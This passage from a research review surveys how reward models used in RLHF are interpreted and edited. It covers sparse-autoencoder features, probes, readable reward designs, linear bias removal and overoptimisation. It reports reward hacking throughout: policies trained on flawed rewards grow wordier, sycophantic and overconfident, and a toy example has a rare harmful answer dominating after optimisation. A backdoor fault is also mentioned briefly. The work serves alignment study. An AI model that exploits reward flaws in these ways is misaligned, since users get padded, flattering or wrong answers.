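Suppression worked less well for paraphrases, where it restored between 26 and 44 percent of the reversed preferences on the same data. It also lowered accuracy on RewardBench 2, from 87 to about 81 percent for Skywork's Llama-based model and from 83 to between 58 and 60 percent for its smaller Qwen-based model. These losses were nearly the same whichever set of 200 features the researchers suppressed. They probably occurred because the method replaces the whole activation with the SAE's approximation, which loses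 information even before any feature is suppressed.

Song and colleagues used a different intervention on their process reward model, which sometimes gave high scores to plainly wrong steps. For example, it gave 0.973 to a step that required a number to be both at least 5 and at most −5. They labelled such steps by hand and looked for features whose activation differed between these and normal steps. They then calculated the score each step would have received with a suspect feature present and with it absent, and averaged the two.

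They report that this reduced the number of wrong steps with high scores and improved final answers on two sets of maths problems, while the same intervention on random features had little effect. This comparison makes it less likely that just any disturbance to the network would have helped. But it doesn't show that the chosen features represent style, as their theory assumes. A feature could also be common in wrong steps because it represents a difficult kind of problem.

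### Probes, and the missing mechanism

Linear probes take less compute than SAEs, but they provide less information about how a model arrives at its scores. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) describes probes on Llama-based reward models trained on a weaker model's judgements. A training method designed to preserve more of the original language model's representations improved how well the probes predicted human preferences from the activations, by 4.9 percentage points on one dataset that the reward models had not trained on. The paper cautions that these results don't show whether a probe relies on refusals, verbosity or some other property that correlates with preference.

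Probe results can also be fragile. Kirin (2026), in *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, first reported that a linear probe on a language model picked the answer people preferred 84.5 percent of the time, and that a more complex classifier did so 95.2 percent of the time. When Kirin repeated the measurements with the same model and data, the figures fell to about 61 and 65 percent, where guessing would give 50.

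Some general claims about reward models are stronger than this evidence supports. Naseem (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment*, writes that probing and intervention studies suggest reward models learn "relatively shallow heuristics". The only source he cites for this is a 2023 review that predates all the SAE studies described here. Riggs and Brinkmann found features that fit the description, but they studied one fairly weak model and drew the features from the pairs with the most extreme scores. They also found features for staying on topic and using correct grammar, which are reasonable things to reward.

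Researchers have identified some features that affect scores, and in the backdoor case they can largely reverse a known fault by suppressing the right ones. They know much less about how features combine, and none of these studies traces a complete circuit, meaning the steps by which particular blocks turn the words of an answer into a score.

The penalty for web addresses would be a manageable place to start. The reward model may incorrectly rank the 199 training pairs where people preferred the answer with the address. If it ranks some of them correctly, the feature may be inactive there, or it may be active but outweighed by other features. The reader who counted the pairs suggested checking which of these happens. This would show whether the model has a crude rule about web addresses or a more complicated one that depends on the rest of the answer.

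## Reward models built to be readable

Ordinary training doesn't require a reward model's score to be made up of parts that people can understand. Some researchers therefore design reward models whose scores come from explicit rules, named qualities or written reasons. This can make the models less accurate, and a part may not compute what its name suggests.

### Decision trees

A decision tree puts each input through a series of yes-or-no tests until it reaches a leaf, an endpoint that holds a reward. Bewley and Lecue (2021), in *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*, learned such trees from comparisons of behaviour in four control tasks. Each test compares one measured quantity with a threshold, such as whether a car is within 1.16 units of its goal.

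The algorithm uses the comparisons to estimate a total value for each trajectory, then spreads that value evenly over the trajectory's steps. A leaf's reward is the average value of the steps that fall into it. Suppose two ten-step trajectories have values of 8 and 2, so each step is worth 0.8 in the first and 0.2 in the second. A leaf with six steps from the first and two from the second gets a reward of (6·0.8 + 2·0.2)/8 = 0.65. The algorithm keeps adding tests that make the steps within each leaf more alike in value, then prunes the tree to balance accuracy against size.

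About 600 comparisons were enough when they came from the true reward. Policies trained on the trees matched a policy trained on the true reward in two tasks and did slightly worse in the other two. Comparisons by 62 people also worked well in two tasks, but failed in the others. In RoboCar, one of the tasks where they failed, the car sometimes drove to its goal and sometimes didn't move towards it at all.

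The tree explained this behaviour. It sensibly rewarded being near the goal, but it also penalised leaving a corridor straight ahead of the starting position, and in some situations it rewarded facing away from the goal. The car always started facing right, and goals on the right were easier to reach, so most successful recordings showed it driving straight ahead. Because the algorithm spreads credit evenly, it gave driving straight some of the credit for reaching the goal.

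Bewley, Lawry and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Learning with Trees*, measured what readability costs. They trained neural networks and trees of about 20 leaves on 1,000 artificial comparisons in three simulated aircraft tasks. The table gives the median loss in performance compared with using the true reward, where 100 percent would be as bad as a random policy:

| Task | Neural network | Tree |
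|---|---|---|
| Flying in formation | 0% | 12% |
| Chasing another aircraft | −3% | 4% |
| Landing | 1% | 5% |

They then compared their best tree for the chasing task, which had 17 leaves, with the true reward. The tree used all four quantities in the true reward and had learned the minimum altitude of 50. It had not learned the ideal distance of 20 from the other aircraft, since the lowest distance it tested for was 43.3. It also used some irrelevant quantities. One leaf gave an undeserved reward for being far away, which they traced to a single step of a trajectory that had earned its high value at other steps.

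Tests of altitude and distance are easy to interpret because the simulator supplies those measurements, but images don't come with them. *Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?* (Kalra and Brown, 2023) replaces each yes-or-no test with a small network that outputs a probability of going left, so that gradient descent can train the whole tree. For complex images, a researcher has to work out what a test detects by looking at images sorted by that probability. Kalra and Brown also found that averaging the rewards of all the leaves tends to guide a policy better than using only the most probable leaf, but only the single leaf's reward can be traced to a few decisions.

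### Nineteen named objectives

Unlike altitude, the qualities of a written answer can't be measured directly, so someone has to judge them. In *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) built ArmoRM by freezing an ordinary reward model with 8 billion parameters and fitting 19 linear outputs to ratings of individual qualities from eight datasets. The outputs include helpfulness, correctness, safety, verbosity and code readability.

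A small second network reads the prompt and gives each objective a weight. The weights are never negative and add up to 1. Safety can therefore count for a lot when a prompt invites a dangerous answer, and for little when it asks for help with maths. The researchers found that most of the objectives correlated strongly with verbosity, so they subtract a multiple of the verbosity rating from each one:

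R = Σ g_i(x)·(r_i − λ_i·r_verbose).

Here g_i(x) is the weight for prompt x, r_i is the predicted rating, and λ_i is the size of the correction. The following example uses invented numbers and gives all the weight to three objectives. The long answer has a verbosity rating of 0.6 and the short one 0.3:

| Objective | Weight | λ | Long answer: rating | Long answer: corrected | Short answer: rating | Short answer: corrected |
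|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| Correctness | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| Safety | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Weighted sum | | | 0.790 | 0.556 | 0.760 | 0.643 |

The table shows why the long answer would win on the raw ratings but the short one wins after the correction. The ratings run only from 0 to 1, so the gaps between answers are small. The final gap here is 0.087, and Nadaf found typical gaps of 0.02 to 0.10 when measuring along the average of the 19 directions. The weighting network's training loss therefore multiplies the score by a learned constant that starts at 100.

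ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, compared with 83.6 for the ordinary reward model it is built on. It was more accurate on reasoning (97.3 versus 86.4) but less accurate on easy chat questions (96.9 versus 99.4). Using named objectives didn't appear to reduce accuracy overall. But ArmoRM was also trained on extra data, including 80,000 pairs from a dataset of step-by-step maths solutions, so the comparison can't establish that its structure caused the improvement.

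The names of ArmoRM's outputs are less reliable than those in the aircraft trees. ArmoRM has two outputs for helpfulness because human annotators rated one dataset and GPT-4 rated the other, following different instructions. Each output predicts the ratings that particular raters would give, and it may rely on any feature that correlated with high ratings. The verbosity correction removes the overall correlation with verbosity on one reference dataset, so the model could still reward length on some kinds of prompt if it penalizes length on others enough to balance this out.

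For any one prompt, the weights are fixed, and a weighted sum of linear outputs is also linear. ArmoRM then works exactly like an ordinary reward head, applying a single direction to the final activation of an 8-billion-parameter network. The 19 names describe parts of that direction, but they don't explain how the network computed the activation or why ArmoRM produces odd results, such as ranking *Gödel, Escher, Bach* first.

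In some reward models, only part of the score comes from named features. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, add four features to an ordinary text score: the answer's length, its toxicity, whether it is a refusal, and its similarity to the prompt. The best result rose from below 0.74 without the features to 0.84 with them, on a measure where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation of preferred from rejected answers gives 1. The length feature, at least, is unambiguous, because a program counts it. But the formula also multiplies the features by the opaque text representation, so the weight on length doesn't give its full effect on the score.

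### Scores made from autoencoder features

Ratings for 19 qualities are expensive to collect. Sparse autoencoders find features without ratings, and a reward model can use those features as inputs. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* describes such a model, SARM, which has two training stages.

They first train an autoencoder on activations from the middle layer of a Llama 3 model, using about a billion tokens of general text. It sees only the activation at the end of each text sequence, which should summarise more than one word. They then discard the layers above the middle, freeze the autoencoder's encoder, and attach a linear head to its features. The head and the remaining layers learn from 80,000 preference pairs with the usual Bradley–Terry loss. The score is

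r = Σ z_i·w_i,

where z_i is the strength of feature i and w_i is its weight. The version built on the 8-billion-parameter Llama has about 65,000 features, but the encoder sets all except the strongest 192 to zero, so each score is a sum of at most 192 terms.

This version scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, while a Skywork reward model nearly twice its size scored 71.8 and ArmoRM scored 66.5. Versions built on a 3-billion-parameter Llama scored 62.5 and 64.2. With that smaller Llama, using the middle layer barely lowered the score, since an autoencoder on the last layer scored 62.9.

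However, high accuracy doesn't show that the features are meaningful. When the researchers replaced the trained encoder with a randomly initialised layer of the same size, the score fell to 68.4, still higher than ArmoRM's. The second training stage also changes the layers that feed the encoder, so a feature that responded to one concept in the original language model may respond to something else after this stage.

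After this stage, the researchers name the features by giving GPT-4o texts that activate them. Some names fit only loosely. The texts for a feature called "Ethical considerations", which raises the score, include a stock offer to answer further questions. The texts for "Derogatory and offensive", which lowers it, include a mild joke about an American, a Briton and a German in a bar. An auditor who read only the names would think the model rewards ethics and penalises abuse, when it may also be rewarding polite closing phrases. The researchers acknowledge that their training method can't guarantee features that match human concepts.

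SparseRM, by Liu and colleagues, leaves the language model unchanged and uses autoencoders that others have already trained. For each task, the researchers find the 128 features that are active more often in preferred answers than in rejected ones, and the 128 with the opposite pattern. They measure how far an answer's activation points along each of these 256 directions, and train a small neural network to turn the measurements into a score. About 1,000 preference pairs are enough. The table compares the accuracy of this method with that of three other inputs to the reward head, using a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters:

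| Input to the reward head | Safety | Adversarial prompts | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen directions | 94.4 | 90.2 | 93.6 |
| Random directions | 93.0 | 88.0 | 90.7 |
| Feature strengths from the autoencoder | 92.4 | 88.4 | 91.4 |
| Whole activation | 94.7 | 90.3 | 93.6 |

Using only the chosen directions is almost as accurate as using the whole activation. When Liu and colleagues used the reward models to filter training data for a policy, the chosen directions improved results by 0.3 to 1.2 points. They attribute this to features that stay stable when the text changes. But random directions come within 3 points on every task, so most of the accuracy doesn't depend on finding the right concepts.

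SparseRM is also harder to interpret than SARM. Its small network can combine the 256 measurements in nonlinear ways, so the score isn't a sum of separate contributions from each feature. Because the features' directions overlap, an answer can also have a large measurement along a feature's direction even when the autoencoder treats that feature as inactive.

### Written reasons

A generative reward model can write its reasons in plain language before it gives a verdict. This format doesn't appear to reduce accuracy, though writing a critique takes much more computation than producing one number. In the comparison by Wang, Xiong and colleagues, GPT-4 Turbo acting as a judge scored 84.2 on RewardBench, slightly above the ordinary 8-billion-parameter reward model. On RewardBench 2, GPT-4.1 scored 72.3, about the same as Skywork's model.

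Benchmarks check the verdict, however, and a correct verdict can follow reasons that did not influence it. The model generates the reasons first, so they can affect the verdict, but both answers are still in its input when it generates the verdict. It may have already selected the longer answer before generating any reasons.

One way to test this is to replace the written reasons with reasons for the opposite choice and let the model give its verdict. If the verdict stays the same, the reasons had little influence on it. If it changes, the model does use the written reasons, but the reasons it writes may still leave out what produced them. A model biased towards length could call the longer answer "more thorough" and then follow that reason faithfully. To detect this, a researcher has to change only the length and check whether both the reasons and the verdict change. He and colleagues' rewriting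 tests showed, for explanations of another model's choices, that plausible wording isn't enough to establish that an explanation is faithful.

### Whether readable models reveal hidden flaws

The main objection to all these designs is that a component can learn a proxy for the quality it is named after. If ArmoRM's helpfulness output rises when an answer uses prestigious words, the increase will appear in the breakdown as helpfulness. An auditor may then trust the score more than if it had come with no explanation.

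Defenders can reply that a breakdown makes errors easier to locate. If padding an answer raises its score, ArmoRM's 19 outputs show which ratings increased, and a researcher can look for the same pattern in the data behind them. An ordinary reward model gives only the total. The argument is strongest for the aircraft trees, where researchers traced a bad reward to a single step. In ArmoRM, they can trace an error to one output and its training data, but the computation inside the large network remains unexplained. Researchers still need rewriting tests and internal measurements, but they can use the breakdown to decide where to start.

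No one seems to have published a case in which a readable reward model was used to discover a flaw that would otherwise have been missed. In RoboCar, the car's behaviour had already revealed the problem, and the tree showed its cause. Researchers found the errors in the aircraft tree by comparing it with the true reward, which is normally unavailable.

The closest case is CartPole, where a cart must balance a pole without leaving its track. Kalra and Brown trained a tree with four leaves on comparisons of random behaviour. The tree learned to reward an upright pole, but it had no clear test for whether the cart was still on the track. In the training data, the pole nearly always fell long before the cart reached the edge, so the comparisons contained little information about leaving the track. Policies trained on this reward performed well from the usual starting position, so watching them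 would not have revealed the omission, which Kalra and Brown call "silent misalignment".

But the researchers knew the true reward and understood the bias in their data, so they knew what to look for. Asking people to find a planted flaw they hadn't been told about would be a stronger test, especially if one group had a readable reward model and another had an opaque one.

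## Editing reward models and checking the result

Researchers can test an interpretation of a reward model by editing the model. If they have correctly identified the cause of a bias, removing that cause should remove the bias and leave the model's other judgements unchanged. They need to check both results, because an edit that made the model give every answer the same score would also remove the bias. An edit that passes this test is stronger evidence for the interpretation than a correlation is. But it is evidence only about the reward model until someone optimises a policy against the edited reward.

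### Removing a direction from the reward head

Suppose an unwanted property moves the final activation along a direction v of length 1. Researchers can take that direction out of the reward head w:

w' = w − (w·v)v.

After the edit, w'·v = 0, so moving the activation h along v no longer changes the score. Removing the v component from h instead gives the same score, because w·(h − (h·v)v) = w'·h.

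In this example, activations have only two entries. The first rises with correctness and the second with length.

| Answer | Activation | Original head (2, 1) | Head after removing (0, 1) | Head after removing (0.6, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, short | (2, 1) | 5 | 4 | 1.0 |
| Correct, long | (2, 4) | 8 | 4 | −0.8 |
| Wrong, short | (1, 1) | 3 | 2 | 0.2 |
| Wrong, long | (1, 4) | 6 | 2 | −1.6 |

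The original head scores the long wrong answer above the short correct one. Removing v = (0, 1) gives w' = (2, 0), which scores correct answers 4 and wrong ones 2, whatever their length.

In a real network, researchers have to estimate v, usually as the difference in average activation between texts with and without the property. If the long texts are also correct more often, the estimate might be v = (0.6, 0.8), which gives w·v = 2 and w' = (0.8, −0.6). The new head gives correctness less than half its former weight and penalises length, so a short wrong answer scores higher than a long correct one.

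Estimating v this way also guarantees that the edited head gives both groups the same average score on the texts used for the estimate, because the groups' average activations differ only along v. Evidence that the edit works has to come from other texts.

### Biases that a linear edit can and can't remove

*One Bias After Another* applied this operation to five reward models. Three came from Skywork and one from the Allen Institute for AI, and the fifth was an older model based on the language model DeBERTa. To test for length bias, the researchers used grade-school maths problems, each with a correct answer, a wrong answer of similar length, and a padded version of the correct answer nearly three times as long. The table shows how often each model scored the correct answer above the wrong one:

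| Reward model | Short correct answer, before | After | Long correct answer, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 45.8% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork, Qwen-based (0.6 billion parameters) | 79.3% | 78.9% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork, Qwen-based (8 billion) | 84.9% | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| Skywork, Llama-based (8 billion) | 75.2% | 75.3% | 67.7% | 69.8% |
| Allen Institute, Llama-based (8 billion) | 81.2% | 81.9% | 56.2% | 75.5% |

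The DeBERTa model couldn't judge the maths at all, and its 83.7 percent came from a preference for long answers. The four newer models, whose developers had tried to prevent that preference, instead marked down correct answers for being long. The edit reduced both faults, though the improvement for Skywork's Llama-based model was too small to be statistically significant.

The researchers also tested hedging by beginning answers with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". Before the edit, adding this opening to only the correct answer lowered accuracy by an average of 22.6 percentage points. After the edit, the opening changed accuracy by less than 4 points in every model. But the edit also weakened a reasonable preference. When the Llama-based Skywork model knew the answer to a maths question, it originally scored the direct version higher than the hedged one every time, but did so only 60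 percent of the time after the edit.

In a related test, each answer carried a label of low, medium or high confidence. A good reward model should prefer the high label when the answer is right. Removing the label directions raised the correlation between preferred confidence and correctness from 0.18 to 0.39 in Skywork's larger Qwen-based model, but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 in the Llama-based one, where the directions evidently carried useful information. Removing only half of each component left the Llama-based model's correlation at 0.35.

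The edit had mixed effects on answer-order bias. All five models favoured some positions in a list of options. The edit nearly eliminated this bias in DeBERTa on one set of questions but made no difference in Skywork's Llama-based model.

Sycophancy was hard to remove with this edit. On questions that a reward model could answer correctly by itself, the five models favored a user's wrong suggestion between 24 and 63 percent of the time. On one benchmark, the edit reduced this in the larger Qwen-based model from 36.5 to 16.0 percent. It also reduced agreement with users who were right when the model was wrong, from 57.0 to 16.8 percent. The direction represented agreement in general, and agreeing with a user is often correct.

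The paper also classes sensitivity to the writing styles of particular language models as resistant, mainly on the grounds that the signal is mixed with content. This sensitivity is weak, with an average correlation of about 0.1 between the reward and how typical an answer is of a given model.

The edits reduced general accuracy only slightly. The five models' average on RewardBench 2 was 70.1 before editing and 69.3 after the researchers removed several biases together. However, accuracy does not measure changes in the scale of rewards. In one Skywork model, removing the hedging direction reduced the average reward gap between chosen and rejected answers from 20.2 to 5.2. In RLHF, this has roughly the same effect as making the penalty β four times as strong, so the policy would learn much less from the same preferences.

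### Editing compared with retraining

Each of these edits targets a single bias. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) removes several directions together and compares the result with retraining. It introduces RewardHackBench, a set of 1,203 pairs in which one answer is good and the other has a flaw that a reward model might miss, such as invented authority, a missing reasoning step or the removal of a necessary caveat. For 784 pairs on law, policy and compliance, two attorneys prepared the good answers, and GPT-5-mini added a flaw to each while keeping the length almost the same. The other 419 pairs came from an existing benchmark.

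Eight reward models with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters scored the good answer above the flawed one in 68 to 84 percent of test pairs, but all of them did badly on some kinds of flaw. One 3-billion-parameter model was right only 21 percent of the time when the flawed answer left out caveats.

For each model, Liu and colleagues chose the three or four kinds of flaw it handled worst. They took the training pairs where the model preferred the flawed answer and averaged the change in activation from good to flawed. This gave one direction per kind of flaw. With P as the projection onto all these directions, the edit is

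w' = w − αPw.

At α = 1, this removes the directions, as in the two-dimensional example. But the researchers chose α on separate validation data, and the best values for the eight models ranged from 1.1 to 2.5. At 2.5, the head penalises the directions with 1.5 times the original strength. This goes further than removing the cause, which was predicted to be enough to remove the bias. The estimated directions may capture only part of the cause, and the penalty may compensate for the rest.

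Another limitation is that the most useful edit varies between datasets. *BiasReducer* addresses this with separate edits for seven attributes: length, verbosity, formatting, confidence, hedging, sycophancy and emoji. For a new dataset, the method ranks the attributes by how strongly they affect the scores and by how much each edit would change them, then combines up to four edits. It doesn't need data on which answers people preferred.

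The table compares both methods with retraining. The HARVE figures are averages over eight reward models, and the BiasReducer figures over five. RM-Bench's hard pairs and Arena-StyleConflict contain cases where the better answer has the less attractive style.

| Method | Test | Original | Retrained | Edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HARVE | RewardHackBench, targeted flaws | 62.3% | 69.6% | 86.2% |
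| HARVE | RewardHackBench, other flaws | 79.9% | 82.1% | 80.9% |
| HARVE | RM-Bench, hard pairs | 56.4% | 57.0% | 61.7% |
| BiasReducer | RM-Bench, hard pairs | 52.5% | 56.7% | 60.8% |
| BiasReducer | Arena-StyleConflict | 32.8% | 37.6% | 50.8% |
| BiasReducer | JudgeBiasBench | 67.0% | 71.6% | 73.9% |

Editing did much better than retraining on the flaws the edits targeted. But retraining did better on the other flaws for five of HARVE's eight models, and on JudgeBiasBench for two of BiasReducer's five models.

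The comparisons probably favour editing somewhat. HARVE's retrained models had only about 157 flawed pairs, mixed with five times as many ordinary pairs, and some of the models barely changed. BiasReducer also selected its edits after processing the benchmark's answers, which weren't used in retraining. The edits removed most of a harmful reliance on style, but the resulting 50.8 percent on Arena-StyleConflict is about what random guessing would score.

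### Checking the effect on a policy

The HARVE experiments used only benchmarks for reward models, while *One Bias After Another* used edited reward models for best-of-N sampling. With 64 candidates per prompt and a length direction estimated from similar prompts, the average strength of the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.10 to 0.04. On maths problems, the accuracy of the selected answers rose from 62.1 to 62.8 percent. The researchers did not train a policy.

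*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* introduces CIRM, a method that works on individual neurons throughout the network. The researchers measured five properties of 500 examples: length, number of paragraphs, words shared with the prompt, exclamation marks and bold text. They found the neurons whose activity correlated most with each property and held them at their median values whenever the reward model scored an answer. This affected less than 2 percent of neurons, mostly in early layers.

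CIRM barely changed the reward models' accuracy. On RewardBench pairs where the preferred answer was shorter, FsfairX's accuracy rose from 77.9 to 78.0 percent. A simple penalty of 0.001 reward points per character raised it to 85.1 percent, but lowered accuracy by 1.7 percentage points on pairs where the preferred answer was longer.

The researchers then used the reward models to label answers to 60,000 prompts and trained two language models on the labels with direct preference optimisation. Applying CIRM to a 2-billion-parameter reward model raised the trained Llama 3 policy's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo from 47.5 to 50.1 percent, or from 37.5 to 41.9 percent after a statistical correction for length. Across both policies and both reward models, however, average answer length changed by at most about 2 percent. The policies usually improved, but apparently not because CIRM had removed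 a preference for long answers.

BiasReducer's experiments provide clearer evidence that an edit can carry over to a policy. The researchers trained two small language models using group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several answers to a prompt and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. The reward came from RM-Mistral-7B, either original or edited, and Claude Sonnet 5 judged the results:

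| Policy | Reward model | Quality (1–10) | Unnecessary verbosity | Sycophancy | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Before training | 4.24 | 0.53 | 0.06 | 274 |
| Qwen3-4B | Original | 4.29 | 0.74 | 0.08 | 331 |
| Qwen3-4B | Edited | 4.53 | 0.58 | 0.04 | 285 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Before training | 3.85 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 301 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Original | 4.02 | 0.70 | 0.11 | 318 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Edited | 4.01 | 0.55 | 0.03 | 291 |

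Training on the original reward made both policies wordier and more sycophantic, and the edit prevented most or all of this without lowering quality. But RM-Mistral-7B was among the models that BiasReducer improved most, and the judge was a language model. The table also does not measure overconfidence or factual accuracy.

### When correcting one bias strengthens another

Those omissions matter because removing one bias can lead a policy to exploit another. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) call this reward bias substitution in their paper of the same name, which shares three authors with *One Bias After Another*.

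Suppose, for example, that a reward model gives 1 point for length and 1 point for confident wording. The reference policy writes two kinds of answer equally often, one long and hedged, the other short and confident. Both score 1, so the best policy in RLHF keeps them at 50 percent each. If researchers remove the reward for length, the long answers score 0 and the short ones still score 1. At β = 1, the share of confident answers then rises to 73 percent, although the reward for confidence is the same.

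The result depends on the reference policy. If the policy gives only long, confident answers and short, hedged ones, the same edit lowers the share of confident answers from 88 to 73 percent. A benchmark that scores a fixed set of answers would give identical results in both cases.

Lamparth and colleagues prove a general version. They construct four situations that differ only in the reference policy. The same correction succeeds in the first, improves quality but shifts another bias in the second, shifts another bias without improving quality in the third, and only lowers quality in the fourth. No score computed from a fixed set of answers can distinguish the four, even if the true reward is known. Comparing quality and other biases in policies trained before and after the correction can distinguish them, but only for the biases that are measured.

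The proof shows what can happen, not how often it does. For evidence of substitution in practice, the researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B with GRPO, using Skywork's Llama-based reward model with a length penalty:

R' = R − λ·(number of tokens)/100.

They used λ = 0, 4 and 8, with four training runs for each. As λ rose, average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. The policy's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on open trivia questions fell from 56 to 41 percent. Its confidence also became a worse predictor of whether it was right. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change, and sycophancy didn't change significantly. Without the penalty, confidence and trivia accuracy stayed at their levels from before training, so the penalty caused the shift.

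The experiment doesn't show that the small rise in confidence caused the large loss of accuracy, or the reverse, since pressure to be brief could have produced both. Hedging adds words, and this reward model already penalised it heavily. In *One Bias After Another*, a hedged opening reduced the reward model's accuracy by 27 points.

A length penalty also differs from an edit because its strength is fixed in advance instead of fitted to a measured bias, so it can easily overshoot. In the maths test, this reward model already penalized long correct answers. The result is therefore good evidence that correcting one bias can make another worse, but weaker evidence that a carefully fitted edit would do so. The result also comes from only one small policy and one reward model.

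Lamparth and colleagues also tested two published corrections for length with best-of-N sampling. One estimates how the reward rises with length across all prompts and subtracts that trend. It cut the average correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04 across pooled answers to different prompts. But among answers to the same prompt, all four newer reward models scored shorter answers higher after the correction, and for three of them this bias was stronger than their original length bias in either direction. The pooled correlation depends on each prompt's unknown offset, which doesn't affect best-of-N sampling. The linear edit from *One Bias After Another* did better and still improved results for four of the five reward models.

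None of the 30 published corrections that Lamparth and colleagues reviewed came with enough evidence to rule out substitution. That standard is demanding, and ordinary benchmarks are still informative. The paper cites an experiment with ten reward models in which RewardBench accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.75 with results under best-of-N sampling and 0.61 with results after reinforcement learning. BiasReducer's later tests come closer to the standard because they measure verbosity and sycophancy in trained policies, but they do not measure confidence, where the length penalty caused harm.

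### Whether the edits needed an interpretation

Most of these edits required little understanding of how the reward model works. HARVE needs pairs of answers that fool the model, and the same pairs could serve as training data. Its directions have names only because the researchers sorted the pairs by type of flaw. For length, subtracting a fixed amount per character changed the reward model's choices far more than CIRM's intervention on neurons did.

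BiasReducer directly tests whether an interpretable feature gives the right edit. Its encoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but the researchers trained particular features to represent particular attributes. Removing a feature's decoder direction from the reward head improved accuracy by only 0.4 to 0.6 points on the three benchmarks, while removing the direction in which activations actually varied with the feature improved it by 6 to 16 points. A feature can therefore detect an attribute well even though removing its decoder direction does little to remove the attribute's effect on the score. The more effective direction also includes anything that tends to accompany the attribute, so its success doesn't show that the named attribute alone caused the bias.

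Interpretation was more useful for deciding what to correct. Applying the single edit that had worked best on earlier data raised accuracy on JudgeBiasBench by 1.0 point, while choosing an attribute for each dataset raised it by 6.0 points. On RM-Bench, though, the single edit did slightly better. Retraining can use the same kind of information. RewardExplainer used it to create targeted pairs, and *SAFER* used it to change safety data. A fair test would give an editing method and a retraining method the same diagnosis and examples, then train a policy on each resulting reward model and measure several biases in both.

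## What interpretation must achieve for alignment

Interpreting a reward model helps alignment only if it reveals something about the policies developers train on it. A reward model's errors predict a policy's behavior less reliably than they seem to, because some large errors never affect the policy and some rare ones come to dominate its behavior.

### Overoptimisation

When a policy optimises an imperfect reward model, its score on that model keeps rising, but its true quality often rises for a while and then falls. Overoptimisation begins when true quality starts to fall. Gao, Schulman and Hilton were the first to measure this carefully, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human labels would have cost too much, so they used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of human labellers. They had this "gold" model label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained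 smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the labels. They then optimised against the smaller models and tracked the gold score.

They measured the amount of optimisation by d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the starting policy. Two formulas fitted the gain in gold score:

best-of-n sampling: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β·log d).

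Here α describes the early gain and β how quickly it wears off (this β isn't the RLHF penalty). With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gain from best-of-n sampling peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5 and returns to zero at d = 5. Its divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so the peak comes at about 1,400 samples per prompt. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula using data up to n = 1,000, then found that it held up to n = 60,000.

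Bigger reward models and more data gave better gold scores. A KL penalty had the same effect as stopping early and did not improve the gold score at a given KL distance. The researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings.

Part of the shortfall comes from selecting for noise. If the score is true quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with equal variance, an answer that scores 4 above average is expected to be only 2 above average in quality. But this kind of noise never makes quality fall, because higher-scoring answers are still better on average. The observed decline must therefore involve other kinds of error, such as hugely inflated scores for unusual answers.

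Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, added the amount of preference data to the picture. With M comparisons and a divergence budget K, the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K).

They tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and up to 300,000 comparisons. The formula explained 97 to 99 percent of the variation. According to the formula, more data improves safety very slowly. Doubling the comparisons from 150,000 to 300,000 raises √log M by about 3 percent, and a developer should let the budget K grow only about as fast as log M.

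Such laws help a developer decide when to stop, but they don't show which behaviour will go wrong. The theory behind the newer one treats answers as unrelated random draws, so it can't account for a flaw that thousands of answers share, such as padding. Other methods also work without identifying the errors. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) combines several reward models, and *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) looks for a policy that does acceptably well under every reward function close to the learned one.

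### Low error and high regret

Developers usually check a reward model on held-out preference pairs. According to Lamparth and colleagues, Fluri and colleagues (2025) showed that a bound on a reward model's expected error can't in general guarantee low regret. The error is averaged over the answers in the data, but optimisation moves the policy to other answers.

A made-up example shows how badly this can go. A reference policy writes three kinds of answer, and the reward model is wrong about only one of them. The last column applies the formula π ∝ π_ref·exp(r/β) with β = 1:

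| Answer | Share before | True reward | Learned reward | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 49.95% | 1 | 1 | 5.7% |
| Mediocre | 49.95% | 0 | 0 | 2.1% |
| Harmful | 0.1% | −1 | 10 | 92.2% |

Before optimisation, the reward model's average error is only 0.011, and it picks the better answer in 99.6 percent of pairs from the reference policy where one answer is truly better. Yet optimisation lowers the average true reward from 0.50 to −0.87. A policy optimised on the true reward with the same penalty would have reached 0.73, so the regret is 1.60.

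A stronger penalty of β = 5 limits harmful answers to 0.7 percent of the output, but the average true reward is then 0.54, hardly better than before training. It also helps little if the harmful answer is initially rare. If it were ten times rarer, adding 2.3 to its learned reward would cancel the difference at β = 1.

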